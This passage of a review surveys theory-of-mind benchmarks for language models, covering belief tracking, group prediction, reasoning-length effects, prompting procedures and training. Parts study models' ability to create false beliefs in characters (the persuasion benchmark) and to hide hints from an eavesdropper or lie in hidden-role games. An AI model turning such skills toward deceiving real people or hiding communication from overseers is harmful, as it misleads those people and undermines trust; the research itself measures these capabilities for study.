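| Method | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 90.3% | 62.0% | 49.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| HopTrace | 91.8% | 67.0% | 72.8% | 70.3% | 81.0% |
| Extended thinking | | | | 60.5% | 57.9% |
| HopTrace with extended thinking | | | | 83.2% | 85.8% |

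With chain-of-thought prompting, scores fall with each added order of belief. With HopTrace, the only large fall is between first and second order, and scores are higher at fifth order than at second. This makes sense because the model writes the same records whatever the question is, and the program can follow five layers of belief as easily as two. The remaining mistakes come from the records. On a set of 90 questions, HopTrace got 73% right with records written by a model and 100% with correct ones.

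With correct records, the program could hardly score below 100%, because it finds answers by the same rules that You and colleagues used to define the right ones. Replacing the program with the language model is more informative. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well when they had to apply the rules to the records themselves, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell to 29% and Gemini 3 Flash to 34%. The two stronger models could evidently follow a chain of beliefs once they had written down who saw what and had rules for using it. This is better evidence that models fail to keep good records than the results of SymbolicToM, where a program always did the tracking.

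### When a group does what nobody wants

In all these tests, the right answer is somebody's belief. Larger groups can also do things that you couldn't predict from any single member's beliefs or wishes. Suppose Ruth, Omar, Lena and Max are planning a day at a lake. Each would rather stay at home but thinks the others want to go, so each says yes, and they all go. Psychologists call this the *Abilene paradox*.

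The example involves only second-order beliefs, but there are 12 of them, because each of the four people has a belief about what each of the other three wants. All 12 are wrong. A reader also has to know that people often go along with what they think the majority wants. Someone who only added up the four private wishes would predict that everyone stays at home.

*GroupToM-Bench* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of reasoning with 240 scenarios, each a conversation accompanied by a picture. Some questions ask what individuals believe, want and intend. Others ask about hidden tension in the group, the effect of things like rank, what the group will do, and why. For most questions, any combination of four options can be correct, so guessing would score about 7%. The table shows average scores for questions about individuals and about groups, and a separate score for how well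 each respondent predicted what the group would do.

| Respondent | Questions about individuals | Questions about the group | Predicting what the group does |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 89% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 56% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 74% | 53% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 50% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 48% | 44% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71% | 43% | 34% |

People did about equally well on questions about individuals and questions about groups, while every model scored at least 18 points lower on groups. The format explains little of this gap, because the questions about predicting what the group does have the same format as those about individuals. GPT-5 graded the written answers, including its own, to two of the four kinds of group question, but the models also did badly on the other two, which needed no grader.

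Tang and colleagues read 100 wrong predictions by GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-8B. The most common mistake, accounting for 48% of GPT-4o's errors and 61% of Qwen's, was to expect the group to talk things through and agree on something sensible. In the lake example, a model making this mistake would predict that somebody admits to wanting to stay at home and the others gratefully agree.

That prediction is sometimes reasonable, since real groups often do sort things out. The experts who wrote the scenarios deliberately included points where they expected simple reasoning to fail, so a respondent who always predicted trouble might score well without understanding the group. A good check would be to have the group vote by secret ballot, with everyone's private wishes unchanged. The four colleagues should then stay at home, and a model that understands why they went to the lake should change its prediction.

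GroupToM-Bench doesn't vary the number of people, so it can't show whether larger groups are harder to predict. The gap may also not be due to reasoning alone. Tang and colleagues suggest that safety training might make models reluctant to predict that a group will do something harmful or irrational, even after correctly identifying what each member is hiding.

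## Whether longer reasoning and extra training remove the difficulty

More time to think should prevent many of the mistakes models make about what people know if those mistakes are careless, but models that never learned how to work it out should need more training. Extended thinking roughly tripled scores on HopToM's deepest questions and helped Claude with several kinds of altered Sally-Anne story, so some of the mistakes look careless. But on other tests, models trained to reason at length have done no better than ordinary ones, and sometimes worse.

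### Reasoning models that did worse

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025. It compared each reasoning model with a non-reasoning model from the same family, which gave five pairs. On ToMBench, which uses short stories, the reasoning model scored 0.6 to 5.5 points higher in all five pairs. It scored 0.5 to 5.7 points lower in all five on ToMATO, which uses conversations between role-playing models, with questions such as how Liam feels when he notices that something is bothering his friend Ethan and tells him so.

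The biggest differences were on HI-TOM, where the reasoning model did worse in three of the five pairs. DeepSeek R1 got 55% right and DeepSeek V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, got 69%. On fourth-order questions, R1 got 20% and V3 got 61%.

Gong and colleagues attribute this to a difference between social and formal reasoning. In mathematics, a model can check each step before going on. Reasoning about beliefs and feelings allows few such checks, so a model that keeps reasoning may replace a right answer with a wrong one. This explanation fits ToMATO better than HI-TOM. The reasoning models did worst on HI-TOM, even though its answers follow from fixed rules about who saw what, which a model can use to check its steps.

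A simpler explanation for the HI-TOM results is that the models reached their output limit before they finished. Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) wherever they could set a limit. That is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English text. R1's wrong answers on HI-TOM clustered at that length, so many of them were probably unfinished.

*Active Confusion Expression in Large Language Models* (Du, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested some of the same models on HI-TOM with a limit of 8,192 tokens. In the table, DeepSeek R1 uses thinking and DeepSeek V3 does not.

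| Model | No thinking, 2,048 limit | Thinking, 2,048 limit | No thinking, 8,192 limit | Thinking, 8,192 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56% | 48% | 52% | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59% | 68% | 56% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 69% | 55% | 70% | 77% |

Without thinking, the models scored about the same in both studies. With thinking, they scored 20 to 27 points higher under the longer limit. The studies differed in other settings too, and Gong and colleagues call some of their runs "unconstrained", so the limit may not explain the whole difference. But the limit would also explain several of Gong and colleagues' other results. When they stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48% to 71%. OpenAI's o3 scored 84% at its lowest effort setting and 69% at its highest, which would happen if longer reasoning reached the limit more often.

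Gong and colleagues also suspect that answer options distract reasoning models. When they removed HI-TOM's 15 options, R1's score rose from 55% to 69%, while the score of Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off fell from 56% to 51%. They conclude that reasoning models look for ways to justify an option instead of working forwards from the story. They may be right, but 15 options also give a model more to write about before it reaches its output limit. Having models think before seeing the options helped on HI-TOM but not on ToMATO or ToMBench, where a question can have many sensible answers that aren't among the options.

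The HI-TOM results suggest that models can do the reasoning but lose marks through slips, as long as they have room to finish. ToMATO offers stronger evidence against longer reasoning, although the differences are small. Thinking also seems to help with some mental states more than others. On ToMBench, R1 beat V3 by 9 points on beliefs but trailed it by 2 on desires, and thinking raised Qwen3-8B's score by 18 points on beliefs and only 2 on desires. The GPT models showed no such pattern. Longer reasoning can help a model combine facts from a story, but it can't add knowledge of what people tend to want.

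### More effort, different mistakes

*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) tested o1 and o3-mini on a reworded version of ToMi at three reasoning effort settings.

| Model and effort | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
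| o3-mini, high | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, medium | 96.0% | 45.5% | 70.8% |
| o1, high | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

More reasoning effort left o3-mini's average score unchanged but changed which questions it got wrong. At high effort it got nearly every false-belief question right and most true-belief questions wrong, the same bias that o1-preview had shown. This pattern would be expected if the model matched the story to a familiar type and more reasoning made it more likely to give the usual answer, but carelessness wouldn't produce it. o1 had the same bias at every setting, but more effort reduced it.

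These models are now old, and some of the true-belief errors may come from ToMi's faulty answer key. In Du and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 scored 98% on ToMi. Such a bias could have caused only a few wrong answers, though they don't report true-belief questions separately.

Here, reasoning models didn't consistently beat ordinary models that wrote out their steps, though they usually do very well in mathematics and programming. On three other social benchmarks, more reasoning effort didn't consistently improve o1's results. All the reasoning models also wrote much more for ToMi questions about someone's mind than for factual ones, and they got nearly all the factual questions right.

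On the reworded ToMi, R1 went through an average of 9.7 separate lines of thought when it answered wrongly and 6.2 when it answered correctly. On MMToM-QA, the benchmark about a person searching a home, the averages were almost equal, at 6.8 and 6.5. Hard questions take longer and are also more likely to be answered wrongly, so long wrong answers don't show that long thinking causes mistakes.

### Telling the model how to think

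Researchers can also give a model a procedure instead of more time. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the simplest, SimToM, which uses two prompts. In the first, the model receives the story and identifies which events a named character knows about. In the second, it receives only those events and answers the original question.

Suppose a barista fills a cup with whole milk, and a colleague swaps it for oat milk while she isn't looking. The barista adds cinnamon, and the customer takes the drink. A model is then asked what kind of latte the barista thinks the customer got. If the task is split into two prompts, the first should remove the swap, so that the model reads only about whole milk and cinnamon when it answers the second.

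SimToM raised GPT-4's score on ToMi's false-belief questions from 26% to 88%, compared with 74% for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. When Wilf and colleagues combined both steps in a single prompt for GPT-3.5, the method worked much less well. With one prompt, the events a character missed are still in the text when the model answers, and Jung and colleagues found that models have difficulty ignoring such events even when they can identify who missed them.

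SimToM depends on the story showing what a character could see. Often a reader has to work backwards from what people do, and Kim and colleagues designed *thought-tracing* for that. It works like this:

1. A language model picks out the person's actions and notes what the person perceives at each point in the story.
2. It proposes four guesses about what the person is thinking and gives them equal weight.
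3. At each new point, it updates every guess.
4. When the person does something, the model rates how likely the action would be if each guess were true, and the guesses that explain it best get more weight.
5. If a few guesses hold nearly all the weight, the program draws a new set of four, favouring the heavier ones. If the guesses have become too alike, the model rewords them.
6. The model summarises the weighted guesses at each point, and answers questions with the story and these summaries in front of it.

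If *p*ᵢ is the rated likelihood of the action under guess *i*, the weight of that guess is

*w*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₄).

Suppose Ruth walks into the office and opens the drawer. The four guesses are that she thinks the keys are in the drawer, that she wants a pen, that she thinks the keys are on the shelf, and that she thinks they are in the box. If the ratings are 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the weights are 0.56, 0.31, 0.06 and 0.06. The first guess is the best explanation, but the second remains plausible until Ruth does something else.

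Thought-tracing raised GPT-4o's score on the reworded ToMi from 59.5% to 76%. Removing the step that records what the person perceived lowered the score by 16.2 points, erasing nearly all of the gain, while giving all the guesses equal weight lowered it by only 4.2. This is consistent with the view that models lose track of who saw what.

Thought-tracing did not improve answers about people's goals. On MMToM-QA's questions about what someone is looking for, GPT-4o scored 40% without it and 38% with it. Models often guessed that a person wanted an object they kept seeing. A record of what the person saw would not correct this error, because the models failed to infer that someone who repeatedly walks past an object probably wants something else.

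#### One person's version inside another's

Filtering a story once isn't enough for "Where does Omar think Ruth thinks the keys are?" Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*, handle such questions by filtering repeatedly, with a method called RecToM:

1. A language model turns each sentence into a simple fact, and a program records the state of the scene after every event.
2. For the first person in the question, the method keeps what that person could observe and fills the gaps with what they last believed.
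3. It treats the result as the whole story and repeats the step for the next person.
4. The model answers a plain question of fact from the last version.

In the office, Omar's version of the story includes Ruth putting the keys in the drawer, Ruth leaving, and his own move to the shelf. Ruth's version *within Omar's* contains only the first of these moves, so the question becomes "Where are the keys?" and the answer is the drawer. If *V*ₐ(*P*) is person *a*'s version of story *P*, the method answers from *V*_Ruth(*V*_Omar(*P*)). Applying the same person's filter twice changes nothing,

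*V*ₐ(*V*ₐ(*P*)) = *V*ₐ(*P*),

so what Omar thinks he believes is simply what he believes.

On 400 HI-TOM questions, GPT-5.4 scored 77.75% with chain-of-thought prompting, 89.75% with SimToM and 100% with RecToM. The perfect score is surprising because the benchmark's answer key contains conflicts, so the answers to these questions must have matched RecToM's rules. On FANToM, where answers depend more on judging what people heard, RecToM raised GPT-5.4's score from 88% to 97.5%. In some of the remaining errors, the model treated someone who heard only the end of a conversation as having heard all of it.

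GPT-5.4 still got 100% on HI-TOM when it updated the states itself instead of leaving this to a program. It got 93% when it filtered events but kept no written state of the scene. This is better evidence for the record-keeping view than SymbolicToM, because the model did the tracking. But the researchers supplied the procedure, and the task description gave the rules about who could see what. RecToM also used about 6,600 tokens per question, eleven times as many as chain-of-thought prompting, and Lei and colleagues didn't compare it with free reasoning of the same length. In Du and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 reached 96% on HI-TOM with about 1,800 tokens and no special procedure.

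#### Stepping in when the model is confused

Du and colleagues compared 100 right answers by DeepSeek R1 with 100 wrong ones. The wrong ones were longer and contained more words such as "tricky" and "confused". They used such words as a signal:

1. A language model reads the story and keeps a written description of where every person and object is after each event.
2. A program watches the reasoning for any of 15 words that suggest confusion.
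3. When one appears, the program stops the reasoning and inserts the description of the scene.
4. The model carries on from there, and the program can step in again up to a set number of times.

A 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1 scored 69% on HI-TOM without interruptions, 77% with up to three, and 79% with up to five. With up to five, it also used fewer than half as many tokens as it did without interruptions. Interrupting it at ordinary words such as "however", instead of at signs of confusion, still raised its score to 74%.

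Some of the gain probably came from finishing within the 8,192-token limit, since the model's original reasoning averaged 7,541 tokens. Stronger models had little room to improve. Qwen3-32B with thinking already scored 88%, and the method added less than a point. A written scene seems to help mainly models that would otherwise lose track.

### Training that helps only on familiar tests

Unlike prompts and written notes, *reinforcement learning* changes the model itself. The model attempts many questions, and training makes the kinds of response that earn a reward more likely. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on questions from HI-TOM, ExploreToM and FANToM. A correct answer earned 1 point, and the correct format earned 0.1.

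Training the model on FANToM's two-option false-belief questions raised its score on them from 27% to 91.5%. Its score on questions asking which people in the same kind of conversation knew something went from 43% to 41%. If it had learned to work out who heard what, it should have improved on both.

The HI-TOM results are odder because scores rose with the order of the question. A model trained on first-, second- and third-order questions scored 73%, 77.5% and 87% on them, and 94% on fourth-order questions, which were not in its training. Training only on fourth-order questions lowered its first-order score from 66% to 35%. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model had picked up patterns in the computer-generated stories. A later audit by You and colleagues makes that likely, because it found that hardly any of HI-TOM's fourth-order questions require four separate events.

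Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, had more encouraging results. They trained models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters on 3,200 questions in the style of HI-TOM and ExploreToM. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 55% to 74% on ToMi, a benchmark it wasn't trained on. But ToMi also consists of computer-generated stories about moved objects, so this shows only that the gains carried over to a similar benchmark.

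The smaller models stopped writing out their reasoning. One with 1.5 billion parameters improved its HI-TOM score from 41% to 79% while its responses became 88% shorter. Training a model only to reproduce the right answers, with no reward for reasoning, worked as well or better in most cases. Lu and colleagues suggest that the tests may not require simulating minds step by step. That seems right about written steps. But a model could still track beliefs internally, as Prakash and colleagues showed Llama 3 70B doing, so a short response doesn't prove that it used a shortcut.

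### Training on harder questions

Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) thought the questions used in earlier training were too easy to game. For *Social-R1*, they had experts write 800 harder ones, called ToMBench-Hard, about beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions, knowledge and non-literal speech. People scored 89%, while o3 and DeepSeek R1 scored below 61%. In one question from the original ToMBench, a robot called Grimmo lives underground and has never seen the sky or a human. It spins on the spot, and the model has to say what it might be imitating. The answer is a glowing mushroom spinning in the wind. "A dancer" also sounds plausible, but Grimmo can't know about dancers.

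Wu and colleagues used 700 of the questions to train versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and held back 100 for testing. Besides right answers, they rewarded good reasoning. GPT-4o judged whether the model first noted social cues, then interpreted them, then worked out people's goals, and only then chose a response. A second model judged whether each step was sound. In simplified form, the reward was

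*R* = *F* × *L* × [2*A* + *w*(*S* + *C*)],

where *A* is for the right answer, *S* for the order of the steps, *C* for their content, *F* for the format and *L* for reasoning that is neither repetitive nor too long or short. The weight *w* rose during training. Because *F* and *L* multiply everything else, a right answer at the end of rambling reasoning earned little.

The table covers the largest model in each study that used the standard version of Qwen. It lists gains on the kind of question the model was trained on separately from gains on other kinds. All the models could write out reasoning before answering.

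| Training | Trained kind of question | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sarangi and Salam, on FANToM | FANToM, two options: 27% → 91.5% | FANToM, lists: 43% → 41%; OpenToM: 59% → 60% |
| Lu and colleagues, reinforcement learning | HI-TOM: 52% → 83% | ToMi: 55% → 74% |
| Wu and colleagues, full reward | ToMBench-Hard: 40% → 63%; ToMBench: 62% → 69% | SimpleToM: 62% → 97%; HI-TOM: 55% → 71%; EmoBench: 59% → 70%; TactfulToM: 47% → 51%; SocialIQA: 77% → 78% |

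Social-R1 improved on questions it was not trained on. The largest gain was on SimpleToM, which asks both what a character knows and what the character will do as a result. The model also improved on EmoBench, a test of emotional understanding, and on HI-TOM, whose stories are very different from those it trained on. It improved much less on TactfulToM, which is about white lies, and hardly at all on SocialIQA. On MotiveBench, which is about people's motives, the score rose from 69% to 88%, but this overstates the benefit of training because the untrained model had scored 79% with its thinking switched off.

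Most of the improvement on other tests came without rewards for good reasoning. A version that Wu and colleagues rewarded only for right answers and format gained an average of 12 points on the six tests outside its training, compared with 14 for the full method. On the held-out ToMBench-Hard questions, it gained 11 points, compared with 23. So rewarding good reasoning helped most on the kind of question used in training, while the wider gains came mainly from training on hard, varied questions. The difference in training questions may explain why Sarangi and Salam's model, which was also rewarded for right answers, improved so little on other tests. But the two studies started from different models, so settling this would require training the same model on each set of questions separately.

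These gains are some evidence against the idea that models lack social knowledge because training text leaves people out. Seven hundred questions can't contain much of what a person knows about other people, so the jump from 62% to 97% on SimpleToM is easier to explain if the training taught the model to use what it had already learned. Scores on SocialIQA, which depends most directly on everyday social knowledge, barely changed. This is consistent with the training having added little new knowledge, although the benchmark's faulty questions also limit how much scores can improve.

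Missing knowledge may still matter in situations with no right answer. For *CogFlow*, described in *Think Socially via Cognitive Reasoning*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 5,100 social situations from Reddit, many involving several people in complicated relationships. They used DeepSeek R1 to write and rank possible responses, then trained smaller models with rewards for preferred responses, varied kinds of reasoning and moderate length. People do discuss one another's motives at length in this sort of writing, but R1 condensed the posts and supplied the reasoning, so its blind spots could pass to the new models. The model that scored responses during training matched human judgements only 59% of the time, and the human judges agreed only moderately with one another.

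## Whether correct answers about a story predict conduct in live interaction

Most of the tests so far ask the model questions about a story it takes no part in. Even in SocialMindChange, where the task is to find the best next remark in a group, the model only picks from a list. But an assistant that organises a dinner for four people, or a model that works alongside other models, also has to act on what it infers about them.

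If a model answers questions about a story by inferring what each person knows, it should also be able to use those inferences when it acts. But it might score just as well by learning only how test stories end, and then act as if everyone had the same information it has.

### Mouldy chips

Mary takes a can of Pringles to the supermarket checkout. The chips inside have gone mouldy. Does she know about the mould? Will she pay for the can or report the mould? If she pays, is that reasonable?

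In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) asked these three kinds of question about 1,147 two-sentence stories. The stories cover ten everyday situations in which one person lacks a piece of information, such as buying second-hand goods with a hidden flaw. Mary can't see into the can, so the correct answers are that she doesn't know about the mould, that she will pay, and that paying is reasonable. Each question has two options, so guessing would score 50%.

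| Model | How it answered | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Directly | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Directly | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning model | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning model | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning model | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o's 15% is far below chance, so random guessing doesn't explain it. Its answers consistently blamed people for ignoring things they couldn't have known. GPT-5, which Gu and colleagues added in a later version of the paper, had the same weakness and did worse than o1-preview, a model about a year older, at both predicting and judging behaviour.

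The near-perfect scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because the main character is unaware in every story and a model that always answered "no" to the first question would score 100%. Such a model would have failed Kosinski's true-belief versions, but SimpleToM has no equivalent. The judgement question is also a little ambiguous, because someone could take "reasonable" to mean that buying mouldy chips is a good idea. But this ambiguity doesn't explain the wrong predictions about what Mary will do, and people answered the three kinds of question more consistently than the models did.

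Models predicted behaviour much more accurately when the prompt included their earlier answer about what the person knew. GPT-4o's score rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 67% to 96.9%. Claude's score on judging behaviour also rose, from 24.9% to 84.1%. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step raised its prediction score only to 62.8%. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o's reasoning discussed at some length how dangerous the snake was and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, without addressing whether the neighbour knew about the snake.

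*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* repeated the test in October 2026 on three small open-weight models. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, scoring 99.4% on what people know and 28.9% on what they will do. A reminder raised the second score to 63.2%. A solved question about a similar story raised it to 66% but lowered the model's score on judging behaviour from 26% to 14%, so the example hadn't taught the model to check what people know before answering.

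These results, and the large gain on SimpleToM from Social-R1's training, fit the view that models have an ability they don't always use. But all this work tests whether a model can predict the behaviour of a character such as Mary, and a model could do that perfectly and still act badly itself.

### Making Olivia believe something

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to create beliefs instead of reporting them. The model receives a list of goals, such as getting Olivia into the cafeteria and the laptop into reception, with Olivia believing the laptop is in the break room. It can move people and objects between rooms, put objects in containers and change their settings, but it can't tell anyone anything. Everyone starts in the same room and believes only what they have seen.

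One solution is:

1. Move Olivia and the laptop to the break room.
2. Send Olivia to the cafeteria.
3. Move the laptop to reception.

The order matters because Olivia would see someone move the laptop out of the break room if she were still there. Harder tasks combine up to three such goals, including some about what one person thinks another believes.

Each task also has a question-and-answer version. A program writes a story in which the same goals are met, and the model answers a question about each part of those goals, such as where Olivia thinks the laptop is. It passes only if every answer is right. The researchers tested six models on 600 tasks, of which 440 required at least one false belief, and allowed up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning at each step. Forty people split the tasks, with one person doing each by dragging characters and objects around a screen.

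| Respondent | False beliefs, answering | False beliefs, acting | True beliefs, acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% | 88% |
| People | not tested | 55% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% | 69% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | under 1% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% | 86% |

GPT-5 ranked fourth at answering the questions, but the three models above it did much worse than GPT-5 in live interaction.

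Slater and colleagues describe the gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in terms of *odds*, which compare how often something succeeds with how often it fails. If *p* is the chance of success, the odds are

*p* / (1 − *p*).

A model that succeeds 80 times in 100 has odds of 80 to 20, or 4. Sonnet's estimated odds of success when acting were about an eighth of its odds when answering. Its success rate fell less sharply, from 81% to 48%, which takes the odds from about 4.2 to 0.9.

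That is a drop to about a fifth, while the published figure is a drop to an eighth, and both are large. The published figure comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the number of goals and the setting. It needn't match Sonnet's own results, because the statistical model assumes that false beliefs make acting harder by the same factor for every language model.

GPT-5's two scores were not significantly different, but its answers still said little about which tasks it would complete. Suppose *f* is the share of all tasks that a model fails when acting, and *g* is the share it fails among those where it also got the questions wrong. Slater and colleagues measure how well wrong answers predict failed actions with

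(*g* − *f*) / (1 − *f*).

A value of 0 means wrong answers don't help to predict failure, and 1 means failure always follows a wrong answer. For Sonnet, *f* is 0.53 and *g* is 0.69, which gives 0.36. For GPT-5, *f* is 0.20 and *g* is 0.27, which gives 0.09. GPT-5 got the questions wrong for 102 of the false-belief tasks but still completed 74 of them.

Acting may sometimes be easier because the model can choose a simple plan, while answering the questions requires following a program-generated story. GPT-5 also had a new reasoning budget at every step. Each model attempted each task only once, so some of the mismatches are probably due to chance.

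The comparison with people needs some care because the 40 participants had to pass two practice tasks, which should have raised their average, but were paid a flat fee and may not have tried very hard. They scored about the same as GPT-5 on true beliefs, so they could evidently use the controls, and GPT-5 did better only at creating false beliefs.

The two Haiku models did about as well as people at creating true beliefs but almost never created a false one. True beliefs are often easy to create without a plan, because a character who stays in the room sees everything. Slater and colleagues consider it a good sign for safety that models are worse at creating false beliefs than true ones. For GPT-5, though, the difference was only 8 points, compared with 34 for people.

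They also report that GPT-5 was more sensitive than people to the setting, which could be a hospital, a hotel, a military base, a government building or a wedding. The standard deviation of its false-belief scores across the five settings was about 4 percentage points. Chance alone could produce about that much variation with 88 tasks per setting, so this is weak evidence that GPT-5 relied on the wording.

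The characters in these tasks go wherever the model sends them without asking why, whereas a real person in Olivia's position might ask why the laptop was in the break room.

### Hints for Bob that Eve won't understand

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) turns the word game Decrypto into a test in which other players try to work out what the model is doing. Alice and Bob are partners, and Eve eavesdrops on them.

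1. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords in a fixed order, such as *star*, *jazz*, *thunder* and *plane*. Eve doesn't know them.
2. Each turn, Alice receives a secret code of three different digits from 1 to 4, such as 2-3-4.
3. She gives a public hint for each digit. For 2-3-4 she might say "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff".
4. Bob and Eve each guess the code, and then everyone sees the right answer.
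5. Alice and Bob lose if Bob guesses wrong twice or Eve guesses right twice. They win if they survive eight turns.

On the first turn, Eve can only guess among 24 possible codes. But she then learns which hints went with which digit. Once she has seen "Zeus" and "lightning" used for 3, she will recognise "storm" as another hint for 3, even if she never works out that the word is *thunder*.

Alice therefore has to think about two people who know different things. If Bob guesses right with probability *b* and Eve with probability *e*, and their guesses are independent, the turn passes safely with probability

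*b*(1 − *e*).

Suppose obvious hints give *b* = 0.95 and *e* = 0.6, and subtler hints give *b* = 0.85 and *e* = 0.2. The obvious hints are then safe 38% of the time and the subtler ones 68%. Bob also has to reason about both Alice and Eve. If a hint seems unusually obscure, he should consider what Alice thinks Eve already knows, which is a second-order question.

Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games in which pairs of people played against a model playing Eve. They then replayed the games with a different Bob, keeping the human hints and Eve's guesses the same.

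| Who played Bob | Games won | Average turns survived |
|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 17% | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 5.2 |
| Word-association programs | 0% | 2.7 to 3.1 |

The human score comes from only four wins. The replay also puts the models at some disadvantage, because the hints were meant for a particular human partner. The models did better as Eve. DeepSeek R1 guessed 15 codes across the ten games, compared with eight or nine for the word-association programs.

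Those programs represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar contexts, and contain no language model. As Alice, the program picks a word close to the keyword as its hint, and as Bob it picks the keyword closest to the hint. The same program playing both roles beat teams of every language model tested in that experiment, including GPT-4o, but it lost every game in which it had to guess keywords from people's hints.

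So a high score in Decrypto doesn't always require a model of other minds. Two copies of one program share all their word associations, so neither has to infer anything about the other. That advantage disappears when the partner is a different program. One program might offer "oil" as a hint for *fire*, while "oil" isn't among the thousand words closest to *fire* in the other.

#### What Alice thinks Eve knows

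Lupu and colleagues also stopped the game after Alice had given her hints and asked Alice to predict Eve's guess. Eve guessed right about 52% of the time. All the models except the older Llama 3.1 70B predicted a correct guess on nearly every turn, even the first, when Eve had no basis for one. These included two reasoning models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reminding the models that Eve didn't know the keywords made no difference.

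Alice answers from what she herself knows, which resembles GPT-3's mistake about the beans. A model reading a story has no viewpoint of its own, as Strachan and colleagues pointed out, but in Decrypto it has one and must set aside what it knows. Alice also didn't act on her prediction. If she really expected Eve to guess the code, she should have chosen other hints.

A second experiment adapted a test in which children find pencils in a sweets box and have to say what they had expected. Eve saw the real keywords and had to say what she would have guessed before seeing them, or what another eavesdropper would guess. Most models' answers took into account that neither could have known the right words. None reproduced Eve's earlier guess more than 10% of the time. This standard is very strict because the researchers ran each prompt separately, so the model had no record of the guess and had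 to work it out again.

The conference summary of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, presented at ICML in 2026, compares these gaps to those of children under five. The comparison fits Alice's predictions better than it fits the pencils test, where most models passed the part that young children fail. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results don't show how a current model would play.

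### Hidden roles

Social deduction games add deliberate lying. In Avalon, a majority of Good players tries to identify the Evil players, who know one another and try to blend in. *AVCORP* (2026) uses a simplified version with three Good and two Evil players. They choose teams for quests, discuss the results, and play until one side wins three quests.

A Good player starts with six possible pairs of suspects. If a quest with only that player and Ben on the team fails, Ben must be Evil, and three pairs remain. The player can work this out by logic alone, but deciding whether Ben's loudest defender is his partner or just mistaken requires judging what that person knows and wants.

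Good play also requires changing strategy as evidence comes in. *InMind* (2025) uses recordings of 30 games between people, with notes on the players' strategies during play. It reports that models had trouble with reasoning that develops over time and with adapting their strategy.

### Watching instead of reading

A model that shares a space with others also has to see what they are doing. In *SoMi-ToM*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had three AI players gather materials and build things together in the video game *Minecraft*. In some games, one player secretly tried to slow the others down. Models then answered 1,225 questions with three options each, so guessing would score 33%. People answered a sample of 245 questions.

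| Kind of question | People | Average model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From inside the game: what does each player have? | 90% | 50% | 60% |
| From a video of the whole game: what were the players aiming for, and who did what? | 93% | 67% | 83% |

GPT-4o had the best score on both when it wrote out its reasoning. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

Errors of perception probably explain little of the first and larger gap. The models had a written record of what the players said and of the game's messages to their own character, but only two or three screenshots on average. Most of the mistakes that Fan and colleagues describe are bookkeeping errors. For example, a player makes 12 planks and uses four for a crafting table, but the model still counts 12. In another case, a player sets out to collect three logs and reports finding two, but the model counts three.

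The second kind of mistake is partly social, since the model treats someone's plan as something they have already done. GPT-4o was also worse at working out what other characters had than what its own character had, scoring 54% and 70%, while people scored 89% and 92%. The game sent its messages only to the player concerned, so a model had to infer what others had from what they said and did.

Perception may matter more in the videos, where models sometimes confused Jack with John. But Fan and colleagues read through the errors without counting them, so the share caused by misperception is unknown. Giving the models a full written account of each video would help to estimate it. If their scores then rose to the human level, the errors would be mostly visual.

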